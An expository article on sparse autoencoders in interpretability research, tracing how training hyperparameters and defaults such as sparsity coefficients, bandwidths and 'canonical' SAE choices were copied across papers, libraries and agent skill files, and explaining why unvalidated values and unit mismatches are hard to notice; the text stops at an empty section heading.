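# Hyperparameter folklore and unvalidated defaults in interpretability tools

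## Sparse autoencoders and the settings their users must choose

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks to explain, predict or control their behaviour. Before using one of its tools, a researcher has to choose settings, such as how many patterns to look for, how much data to use, or how large an effect must be before it counts. These settings are hyperparameters, which the user fixes before training or analysis, rather than quantities the program learns from data. A default is the value a tool uses when the user sets none, or the value given in its tutorial for users to copy. Some defaults are supported by an argument or an experiment, but others started as one team's working choice, and later users copied them without checking whether they suited a new model or purpose.

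Much of the evidence about such settings concerns one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Training one involves at least eleven choices, and each is hard to judge without knowing roughly how an SAE works.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE paper, used Pythia-70M, a small model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Many SAEs train on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Others train on the output of a single component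 inside a layer.

Each entry in the vector, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one concept. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, and the resulting interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", so that any one neuron picks up a bit of each.

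This is still a hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that methods like SAEs can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Sensible-looking output from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that its assumptions hold.

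### How an SAE rewrites a vector

An SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and training lowers a loss:

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction. The code z has one entry per latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE together with its direction, and the word "feature" is better kept for the concept that a latent may or may not stand for. The matrices E and D and the bias vectors b and c are learned in training. The columns of D are the latents' directions, and together they form the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λS(z), where S(z) is a sparsity term that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ is the sparsity coefficient, which the user picks. In the original version, S(z) is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of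 the entries.

A toy example shows what λ does. Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the SAE has three latents, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions. For x = (3, 1), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 3, 1 and −1. ReLU then replaces the negative number with zero, giving z = (3, 1, 0). The reconstruction 3v₁ + 1v₂ equals x, so the error is 0, and the L1 term is 3 + 1 = 4.

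The sparser code (3, 0, 0) has an error of 1 and an L1 term of 3. At λ = 0.5, its loss is 2.5 and the two-latent code's loss is 2, so minimising the loss keeps the second latent. At λ = 2, the losses are 7 and 8, so minimising the loss drops it. The vector (3, 1) doesn't determine which code is right.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If x is multiplied by ten, to (30, 10), dropping the second latent adds 100 to the error and reduces the L1 norm by only 10. At λ = 2, the two-latent code then has a total loss of 80, compared with 160 for the one-latent code. Someone who copies λ from another project therefore needs to copy its activation scaling too.

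### Four ways to set the number of active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Users control it in different ways depending on σ.

ReLU SAEs, the original kind, control L0 only through λ. The user picks a coefficient, trains the SAE, checks the resulting L0, and tries again if it is off. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses an automatic tuner that adjusts the coefficient during training until L0 hits a target. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the SAE understates how strongly its latents fire. In the toy case at λ = 0.5, the code (2.75, 0.75, 0) has a loss of 1.875, while the exact code has a loss of 2, so training favours the smaller values. Penalising the number of active latents directly would give gradient descent nothing to follow, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves that number unchanged.

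TopK SAEs drop the penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the k largest entries for each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. With k = 1, the toy code becomes (3, 0, 0), with no shrinkage. However, every token gets the same number of latents regardless of how much its vector contains, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal".

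*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens this limit by applying it to a whole batch. In a batch of n vectors, the n × k largest entries are kept, whichever vectors they come from. If we add a second vector (0.2, 0.5) to the toy case and leave k at 1, the two largest entries in the batch are 3 and 1. Both come from the first vector, so it keeps two latents and the second vector keeps none. In a real SAE of this type, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Outside training there may be no batch to rank, so the method uses a fixed threshold instead, estimated as the average, over many batches, of the smallest entry kept. L0 can then drift away from k on text unlike the training text.

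JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Entries below the threshold become zero and entries above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train them with a penalty of λ times the number of active latents. Because this count is flat and gives no useful gradient, they use an approximate gradient that counts only entries within a narrow window around the threshold. The user must also choose the width of that window, called the bandwidth, and must again find the setting that gives the desired L0 by trial. To get JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64 for comparison, Bussmann and colleagues needed coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. A value of λ chosen for one model is therefore little guide to the right value for another, whereas k has the same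 meaning in every model.

### The choices behind one trained SAE

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the widely used SAELens library, gives a fairly complete list of the settings a user must choose. The table below shows the main ones. Its last column is a judgement based on the few papers discussed after the table, not a count of the literature.

| Setting | What it determines | Do papers usually report it? |
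|---|---|---|
| Model | Whose activations the SAE decomposes | Yes |
| Layer and site | Where in the model the activations come from | Yes |
| Training text | Which concepts occur, and how often | Yes |
| Context length | How many tokens the model processes at a time | Usually |
| Activation scaling | What λ, thresholds and bandwidth mean | Often not |
| Dictionary size | The number of latents; divided by the length of the activation vector, it gives the expansion factor | Yes |
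| λ or k | L0, indirectly or directly | Yes |
| Learning rate | The size of each training step | Yes |
| Token budget | How many activation vectors the SAE trains on | Usually |
| Dead-latent rule | When a latent that never fires counts as dead, and what happens to it | Often not |
| Random seed | The starting weights and often the order of the data | Often not |

The appendix of Bussmann and colleagues is typical. It gives the text, context length, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of tokens, dictionary sizes, and every k and λ, but no seed, activation scaling or dead-latent window. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a similar list in its response to a conference's reproducibility checklist (optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dataset, context length, expansion factor, sparsity levels and layers). It omits the same items, though it does report variation across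 runs. Some papers report more. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, gives the input scaling, the rule for dead latents and all five seeds in the same paragraph as its other settings. SAELens also saves the whole configuration in a file next to the trained SAE, so a reader can often recover what a paper left out if the authors uploaded the SAE.

The rule for counting a latent as dead affects training, because many recipes restart dead latents or add a loss term to revive them. The rule also varies widely between papers. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01%, but add that the cut-off should depend on the case. The drug-discovery study checks for firing over one pass through its data. A report that 7% of an SAE's latents are dead is therefore hard to compare with other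 results unless it includes the rule.

### Four measures of a trained SAE

Researchers mostly judge SAEs by four measures.

- Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between activation vectors and their reconstructions. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the mean vector, so that a score of 1 means the SAE has learned nothing useful.
- Loss recovered comes from running the language model with reconstructions in place of its real activations and measuring how well it still predicts the next token. The score is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* the loss with reconstructions and H₀ the loss with the activations set to zero.
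- Sparse probing takes a concept with labelled examples, finds the few latents whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the SAE has given the concept a latent of its own.
- Automated interpretability scoring has a language model write a description of a latent from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

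None of these measures is neutral. Setting a layer's activations to zero damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, which inflates weak SAEs' scores on loss recovered. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

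Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight evaluations into a suite and used it to compare more than 200 SAEs they had trained. They found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on the more practical tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then audited the suite. Running the same evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE gave somewhat different scores each time. By this estimate, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 in single-latent probing accuracy, or 0.016 in automated interpretability, before a single run of each can separate them. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in just one hyperparameter, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the others,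 a different variant scored best for each seed. Chanin concludes that the suite does not yet distinguish SAEs well enough to guide most decisions about their hyperparameters, although Karvonen and colleagues built it partly for hyperparameter tuning.

### Derived, tuned and inherited values

Theory can determine a setting's value, as with the rule that each dictionary direction must have length one. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every entry of the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 term. Without some constraint, training could keep lowering the penalty without making the code any sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues present this argument and an alternative, which is to weight each entry in the penalty by the length of its direction. The reason for either choice comes from the loss itself, so it holds for any model.

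Other values come from tuning for a stated goal. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store images, tried four dictionary sizes and five values of k on each network. It chose 4,096 latents with k = 32 because reconstruction had levelled off, few latents were dead, and larger dictionaries gave latents that responded to smaller regions of the image. These reasons let a reader with other priorities see what to redo. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the learning rate that gave the lowest reconstruction error in a sweep. That goal is also clear, though a user of the latents might pick a different one. The appendix that reports the sweep also lists k = 64, with a description of what k does, under the heading "Default", which doesn't show where the number came from.

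Users took the remaining values from an earlier paper, library or tutorial without testing them for their own model and purpose. Only these inherited values should be called folklore. The 10-million-token rule for dead latents in Gao and colleagues is a mild case, since the only reason they give is that an earlier team at Anthropic used it. Folklore can be good advice, because the term describes only how users got a value. A number tuned in one paper can therefore become folklore when a later paper adopts it untested. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the JumpReLU bandwidth and found that 0.001 worked well across the models and layers they tried, for activations scaled to a mean square of one, though they suspected that a more principled method existed. Bussmann and colleagues used 0.001 on two models without mentioning a sweep or any scaling.

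### Why a wrong setting is hard to notice

In most of machine learning, a bad setting lowers the score on the task the model was built for. A language model trained with a poor learning rate, for example, predicts text badly. SAE users want the latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. Checking the latents directly would require a list of the features that the language model really uses, and nobody has such a list for a real language model. It isn't even certain that a unique list exists. Barez and colleagues note that when directions overlap enough, several different sparse codes can produce the same activation vector, and they think such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

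Reconstruction error cannot replace the missing list of a language model's true features. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate direction for each, but it would explain nothing. Researchers can know the true features if they generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves. In one such experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 was too low, SAEs with the wrong latents had lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary. Without a list of the model's true features, it is also hard to check how closely artificial data resembles a language model's activations. An SAE with a badly chosen setting still trains, reconstructs activations, and produces thousands of latents for its user to interpret.

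## How training recipes spread through codebases

Others can copy a published training recipe from library code or a tutorial, or inherit it by downloading a finished SAE. Two values of the sparsity coefficient are well enough documented to trace from user to user: the λ = 5 that Anthropic suggested in April 2024, and the λ = 8e-5 from a set of GPT-2 SAEs that a single researcher released earlier that year. Both multiply an L1 penalty, but they differ by a factor of 62,500. How much of that difference is real depends on the units, which people don't always copy along with the number.

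### Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short notes on unfinished work, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In one of these, part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team described how it then trained ReLU SAEs. The loss was

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where zᵢ is the activity of latent i and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The squared error is a sum over all n entries of the activation vector. Before training, the team multiplied all activations by one constant so that their average length was √n. The aim was for the same λ to mean the same thing in models of different sizes.

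For most other settings, the team offered what it called reasonable defaults: λ = 5, a learning rate of 5e-5, and 200,000 training steps on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors. λ rises from zero to 5 over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. The dictionary directions start out random, with the same length, between 0.05 and 1. The team wrote that it set this length "in an unprincipled way" from n and the dictionary size, and that 0.1 was probably fine in most cases.

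The team tested the recipe as a whole more than that phrase suggests. It compared possible changes across several values of λ, dictionary sizes, model sizes and sites. It generally favored changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at about the same loss. But it had not ablated every decision, which would have meant removing each one in turn to see whether it mattered. It also said that it had worked only on lowering the loss, and had not addressed the fact that the loss wasn't what it ultimately cared about.

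This method could not have picked λ, because changing λ changes the loss, and the team pointed out in a companion note that losses with different coefficients are not comparable. The team chose λ by judging which values gave the most useful latents for later analysis, a judgement that outside readers cannot check against a number.

The example in the SAELens v6 migration guide uses the same values: λ = 5, a learning rate of 5e-5, a batch of 4,096 and Anthropic's √n scaling. The training tutorial from Decode Research adds the two schedules, 5% and 20%. The SAELens developers write that they always use "the heuristic init from Anthropic's April 2024 update". They removed the other ways to initialise the decoder, along with other old options, because so many choices were confusing new users. Anthropic had called this initialisation unprincipled, but it became the library's only standard one,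 although users can still adjust the starting length.

The tutorial uses Anthropic's λ but trains for 30,000 steps rather than 200,000, on a one-layer model of children's stories. These choices make sense for a demonstration that should finish quickly, but someone who copies the settings for a larger model gets only about a seventh of Anthropic's training steps.

By 2026 the recipe's name had also become a label for a category of SAEs. In a list of benchmark SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses two families from an existing collection and describes one of them, a set of 54 standard ReLU SAEs, as having the "Anthropic April Update architecture".

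Sometimes people copy a setting along with a reason that no longer fits. *Training SAEs*, a page of practical tips by Stevens, recommends Anthropic's √n scaling for TopK SAEs. It gives Anthropic's reason with k in place of λ, that the same k should mean the same thing across models. Scaling does make λ comparable across models, but k doesn't need it, because k is a count and doubling every activation leaves the ranking of the latents unchanged once the biases have doubled too. Scaling may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as keeping one learning rate usable across models.

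### From GPT-2 SAEs to agent skill files

The other coefficient, λ = 8e-5, comes from Joseph Bloom, then a member of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Bloom (2024) released 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents each in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, all trained on 300 million tokens with this λ and a learning rate of 4e-4. The model card (jbloom, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*) lists the same values, and logs (jbloom, *Jbloom's workspace*) show the same λ and learning rate for an SAE with half as many latents.

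Bloom's post warns that the learning rate, λ and the number of tokens would all probably need tuning for other models. In the README for the training code, *MATS SAE Training*, Bloom called the learning rate and λ "a good bet" for GPT-2 Small, and added that the right λ also depends on the learning rate.

That codebase later became SAELens, and it influenced other libraries. Llamascopium, an SAE library from the research group OpenMOSS, sets λ to 8e-05 in its default training configuration, which is documented in OpenMOSS's *Training*. The default isn't tied to a particular model. In the acknowledgements for the library under its earlier name, OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs*, the developers wrote that its configuration and some training details were "highly inspired" by Bloom's project, but there is no record that this λ value came from there. The developers also send users to their examples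 for "verified hyperparameters", which suggests that they don't regard the built-in defaults as tested advice.

The number also appears in instructions for AI coding agents. Some of these instructions come in skill files, which an agent loads and follows when its task matches the file's subject. Orchestra Research, which publishes a large open library of skill files, wrote one for SAELens. Orchestra Research's *SAELens* (version 1.0.0) trains an SAE on GPT-2 Small with λ = 8e-5. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, currently includes Orchestra Research's *Saelens* (version 1.0.1), which still uses λ = 8e-5.

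A shared number suggests copying but does not prove it. Two people could both start at 1e-4, adjust a little and end up at the same value. With the skill file, though, the overlap goes beyond λ:

| Source | λ | Learning rate | Context length | Activation scaling | Ghost gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MATS SAE Training* | 8e-5 | 4e-4 | 128 | Not set | On |
| Orchestra Research, version 1.0.0 | 8e-5 | 4e-4 | 128 | Not set | Recommended |
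| Orchestra Research, version 1.0.1 | 8e-5 | 4e-4 | 128 | Average length √n | Option removed |
| SAELens, v6 guide | 5 | 5e-5 | 512 | Average length √n | Option removed |

Version 1.0.0 of the skill looks like Bloom's recipe with a different text and a smaller dictionary. It already required SAELens v6 or later, but its example used several options that v6 had removed. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. It renamed the settings, dropped ghost gradients (a method for reviving dead latents) and added the activation scaling from the v6 guide's example, but left λ unchanged.

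### Converting one coefficient into another

That revision matters because λ has units. The first section showed this with a toy example of one vector, and Bloom's release is an example in a real model. Bloom used one λ for all 12 layers, but GPT-2's activation vectors get longer from layer to layer. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that the squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, while the L1 penalty grows only linearly. The same 8e-5 therefore encouraged sparsity less in the later layers, which would help explain why L0 mostly rose with depth.

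The conversion takes two steps. Let E be the summed squared error and S the L1 penalty. Multiplying the activations, and with them the code, by c turns the loss into

c²E + λcS = c²(E + (λ/c)S)

so λ has to be multiplied by c to keep the same balance between error and sparsity. Averaging the error over the n entries, instead of summing it, gives

E/n + λS = (1/n)(E + nλS)

so a coefficient used with averaged error corresponds to one n times larger with summed error.

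If Bloom averaged the error over the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's activations, 8e-5 would correspond to 0.061 with summed error. Converting this to Anthropic's scaling requires the average length of the activations, because c is √768, or about 28, divided by that length. Bloom's post gives neither the length nor the way the error was scaled. SAELens also had an option to normalise the error until v6 removed it. The post alone therefore doesn't establish how Bloom's 8e-5 compares with Anthropic's 5, and 8e-5 may have been a good choice for those SAEs.

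The coefficient in the skill file's example can be compared directly with the one in the v6 guide, because both examples use the same type of SAE from the same library, with the same activation scaling. The larger coefficient, 5, is 62,500 times the smaller, 8e-5. For vectors with 768 entries, which have a squared length of about 768 after scaling, a code whose entries add up to 40 incurs a penalty of 200 at λ = 5 and 0.0032 at λ = 8e-5. With the smaller value, the penalty puts almost no pressure on training to drop a latent that improves the reconstruction even slightly.

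In the advice around the example, Orchestra Research gives 5e-5 to 1e-4 as the typical range and suggests 1e-4 if the latents are hard to interpret, which is still 50,000 times smaller than 5. But the same file has a checklist that includes tuning λ for the desired sparsity and comparing L0 with a target of 50 to 200. Someone who worked through it would probably notice the problem. It is unknown whether anyone has trained an SAE with this pairing.

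Agents make such an error easier to miss, because a person may never read the file. According to the release notes in Orchestra Research's *AI-Research-SKILLs*, one command installs the whole library into agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Since March 2026 the library has also included a skill that runs entire research projects and chooses among the specialised skills by itself. Older copies also remain in circulation. The Chinese version of the Hermes page, Orchestra Research's *稀疏自编码器训练*, and a copy in another public collection, Orchestra Research's *sparse-autoencoder-training*, are both version 1.0.0. A correction to the original would not automatically reach either copy.

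### A broken fix and a wrong formula

Bloom's release had a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients, Anthropic's method for reviving dead latents. Ordinary training gives a dead latent no gradient, so it stays dead. Ghost gradients add a loss term that trains dead latents to fit the error left by the rest of the SAE. This term uses an exponential instead of the usual ReLU because ReLU is flat for negative inputs, while an exponential has a nonzero slope everywhere.

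Bloom's code applied ReLU before the exponential. When a dead latent's input is negative, the result is always 1, because ReLU turns the input into 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. The encoder then learns nothing from the extra term, which defeats much of the term's purpose.

Someone spotted the mistake within a day of the release. Bloom ran ablations and concluded that the SAEs were still quite good, but that he had given ghost gradients too much credit. Bloom had cut the dictionary from about 50,000 latents to 25,000 at around the same time, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents. The corrected version of ghost gradients reduced dead latents further. Still, Bloom's original list of the three most helpful changes ranked ghost gradients first, based on runs in which they weren't working properly.

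SAELens v6 no longer has them. Anthropic had already stopped using them by April 2024, because few of its latents were dying. Bloom's list also included a starting value for the decoder bias. Bloom had used the geometric median of the activations, a central point that outliers affect less than the mean, and recommended either this or the mean to users of the code. SAELens v6 always starts the bias at zero, as Anthropic did in its April recipe. Both practices changed quickly, so the settings in an old tutorial may be outdated.

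Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) gave a newer training recipe, but the first version of the page contained an error. The recipe draws the decoder's starting values from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in each decoder direction. The page originally gave the range as −1/n to 1/n. A direction drawn from the correct range has a length of about 0.58. The wrong range makes it √n times shorter, or about 0.02 for n = 768. A notice at the top of the section now states the correction, but readers who had already copied the formula into code would have had to return to the page to see it.

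### Two recipes for JumpReLU SAEs

The January recipe is for JumpReLU SAEs, and it competes with the original recipe from Google DeepMind, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used to train a large public collection of SAEs. The two differ in nearly every setting:

| Setting | Lieberum and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scaling | Mean squared length 1 | Average length √n |
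| Sparsity penalty | λ times the number of active latents | λ times a sum of tanh terms |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Rise of λ to full value | First 10,000 steps | All of training |
| Learning rate | 7e-5 | 2e-4 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Penalty on latents that don't fire | None | 3e-6 |

Anthropic's recipe mainly changes the penalty. DeepMind's penalty is λ for every active latent, however weakly it fires. Anthropic's is λ·tanh(4a), where a is the latent's activity times the length of its direction. This gives 0.38λ at a = 0.1 and 0.96λ at a = 0.5. The penalty is therefore nearly flat for strong latents, as in DeepMind's version, but for weak latents it has an ordinary gradient that training can follow. Anthropic also uses the approximate gradient around the threshold to train all of the SAE's weights, whereas DeepMind uses it to train only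 the thresholds.

Part of the apparent 2,000-fold difference between the bandwidths is again due to units. Bandwidth, like a threshold, grows in proportion to the activations. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per vector, and √2304 is 48, so DeepMind's 0.001 corresponds to about 0.048 with Anthropic's scaling, which makes Anthropic's bandwidth about 42 times as large. A larger bandwidth gives a steadier but more biased gradient. Lieberum and colleagues found that large bandwidths produced good sparsity but somewhat worse reconstruction, while with very small ones the thresholds failed to train. They chose 0.001 after sweeps over several layers and sites.

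SAELens v6 raised its default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and its default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. The developers said they raised the bandwidth to make JumpReLU SAEs more responsive during training. A difference in units may also have played a part, though they don't mention it. DeepMind's original bandwidth for Gemma 2 2B, converted to √n units, is almost exactly the new default of 0.05, and a user who combined the old default with √n scaling would have had a window 48 times narrower than DeepMind's. The match could be a coincidence, since the new starting threshold is only about a fifth of DeepMind's after the same conversion. The tutorial's example of the DeepMind recipe sets the bandwidth to 0.01, with advice to raise it if L0 isn't falling.

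Anthropic's recipe is no easier to copy exactly. The January note gives λ as around 10 in one sentence and 20 as a reasonable default in another. The SAELens example for the same recipe uses 5. The starting threshold is ambiguous too. Anthropic defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and then sets t to 0.1. Taken literally, that makes the threshold e^0.1, or about 1.1, but the SAELens example sets the threshold itself to 0.1. Either threshold might work well. Anthropic again had not extensively ablated its choices and offered them as a starting point for other groups.

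Decode Research describes Anthropic's version as a bit easier to train, with more hyperparameters, and DeepMind's as needing more tuning and more training tokens. DeepMind's version has still reached far more people, because DeepMind released the SAEs it trained. Anthropic's recipe has spread as text and code, so it only reaches people who train their own SAEs. DeepMind's first collection contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added JumpReLU SAEs for five sizes of the Gemma 3 models.

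### Settings that come with a downloaded SAE

The SAELens developers expect most users to load SAEs rather than train them. Someone who loads an SAE inherits its dictionary size, training text, sparsity level and every other training choice. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026) still uses Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, one of its seven models. Its GPT-2 results therefore depend on λ = 8e-5 and Bloom's other settings. The ghost-gradient bug probably matters less here because the study uses layers 4, 6, 8 and 10, where Bloom found that at least 97.7% of latents were alive.

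Gemma Scope asks for one more choice, since for each layer, site and width it has several SAEs with different values of L0. In the quick-start code on the SAELens front page, that choice is already made: the code loads an SAE labelled "canonical". Google's model card *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp* explains the label. The canonical SAE is the one with average L0 closest to 100, and Google expects it to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". A file in the SAELens repository, as it stood on 22 October 2024, fixes the exact list. This is a convenient rule for picking one SAE out of several, and the word "canonical" makes it sound like more. (SAELens also uses 100 as the default k for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.)

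Even the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 can be some way from that target. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a canonical SAE for Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of 81. The gap can be much larger for transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they predict a component's output from its input. In *Variation of average L0 across layers*, sjgerstner reported that the canonical Gemma Scope transcoders on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, were the ones with the lowest L0 at each layer. Their L0 fell from 88 at layer 10 to 5 at layer 11. If that is right, canonical transcoders are chosen by a different rule from canonical SAEs. A reply in the thread attributed the drop partly to adjusted training ranges, which it said the technical report documented. When asked for the passage, the respondent pointed to a section on sequence position and conceded that the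 answer was an interpretation.

Other researchers have picked different SAEs from the same collection. The Gemma SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had average L0 values between 30 and 73, depending on the layer. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a canonical SAE as the reference for a new method of finding directions. The method's directions matched the SAE's latents with an average F1 score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, of at most about 0.34. A low score could mean that the method finds different things from SAEs in general or only from this SAE, and a comparison at a single L0 can't show which.

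Downloaded SAEs also come with conventions that are easy to overlook. *Compositional Literary Primitives* compared its Gemma SAE with one for Llama 3.1 8B from Llama Scope, a collection by OpenMOSS. The Gemma SAE's directions all have length 1, while those of the Llama latents in the study ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. An activity of 5 therefore adds a vector of length 5 in Gemma, but one of length 4.35 to 10.7 in Llama, depending on the latent. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction, as Anthropic does, makes activities comparable between latents within each SAE.

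### What shared defaults are good for

The plainest reason to use somebody else's settings is to save compute. Training Gemma Scope took over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Few university groups could do that once, let alone repeat it for several values of each setting. Small projects benefit too. Bloom cut training time from 20 hours for an SAE with 50,000 latents to three hours for one with 25,000, with similar reconstruction and L0. Bloom credited published advice for much of the saving, though part of that credit turned out to be misplaced.

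Shared defaults also make papers easier to compare. If two groups study the same latents in the same SAE, a disagreement between them can't come from different training runs. Sometimes the default itself needs studying. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatically written descriptions of latents still hold when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. It used standard public models, SAEs and labels because the aim was to audit what practitioners use. The main pattern held across different dictionary sizes and L0 values on Gemma 3 27B, and results were qualitatively similar on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs that had a different training method and width.

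That check takes far less compute than training a new collection, since Gemma Scope already contains SAEs with several values of L0 at each site. But Lieberum and colleagues used the same bandwidth and learning rate in all their runs, so comparing their SAEs won't show whether a result depends on either.

Decode Research warns people training their own SAEs that the SAELens defaults "may not be optimal for real SAEs". It suggests starting from the values in the configuration file of any SAE trained with SAELens. Copying the whole file is safer than copying only the sparsity coefficient λ, because the file also includes the activation scaling used with it. A coefficient from a file older than v6 may still need converting, because v6 changed how SAELens computes the loss.

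## Two baselines: retraining with a new seed, and random dictionaries

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed, which changes only the starting weights, can leave half of the new latents with no counterpart in the old SAE. If a researcher doubles the learning rate, retrains the SAE and finds the same fraction unmatched, the learning rate may not be the cause. Scores also need a baseline. If a new setting raises an SAE's probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.72, the original score may be no better than that of an SAE with random, untrained dictionary directions, which can also reach 0.69. To judge the effect of any setting, researchers therefore need to compare the results with the change that a new seed causes by itself and with the score of a dictionary that has learned little or nothing.

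### Matching latents between two SAEs

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Feature matching pairs latents across the two SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a strict version that several later studies adopt.

To compare two SAEs, A and B, with three latents each, we first compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in A and every one in B. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

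| Decoder cosines | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

If each latent in A is matched to its nearest neighbour, A2 and A3 are both matched to B2. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.05. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.78 = 2.48, the highest of the six possible totals.

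The next step repeats the matching for the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent fires. Suppose it produces the same three pairs, with cosines of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.60. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. A1 and A2 pass, but A3 fails because its encoder cosine is 0.60. If the encoder matching had paired A2 with B2, A2 would have failed too, regardless of its cosines.

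Other studies summarise the same information differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute decoder cosines of the matched pairs, with no cut-off, which gives 0.83 here. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, only require a latent's nearest neighbour to have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, so all three latents reappear. The same two SAEs are therefore 67%, 83% or 100% consistent, depending on the measure.

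### Testing the 0.7 cut-off

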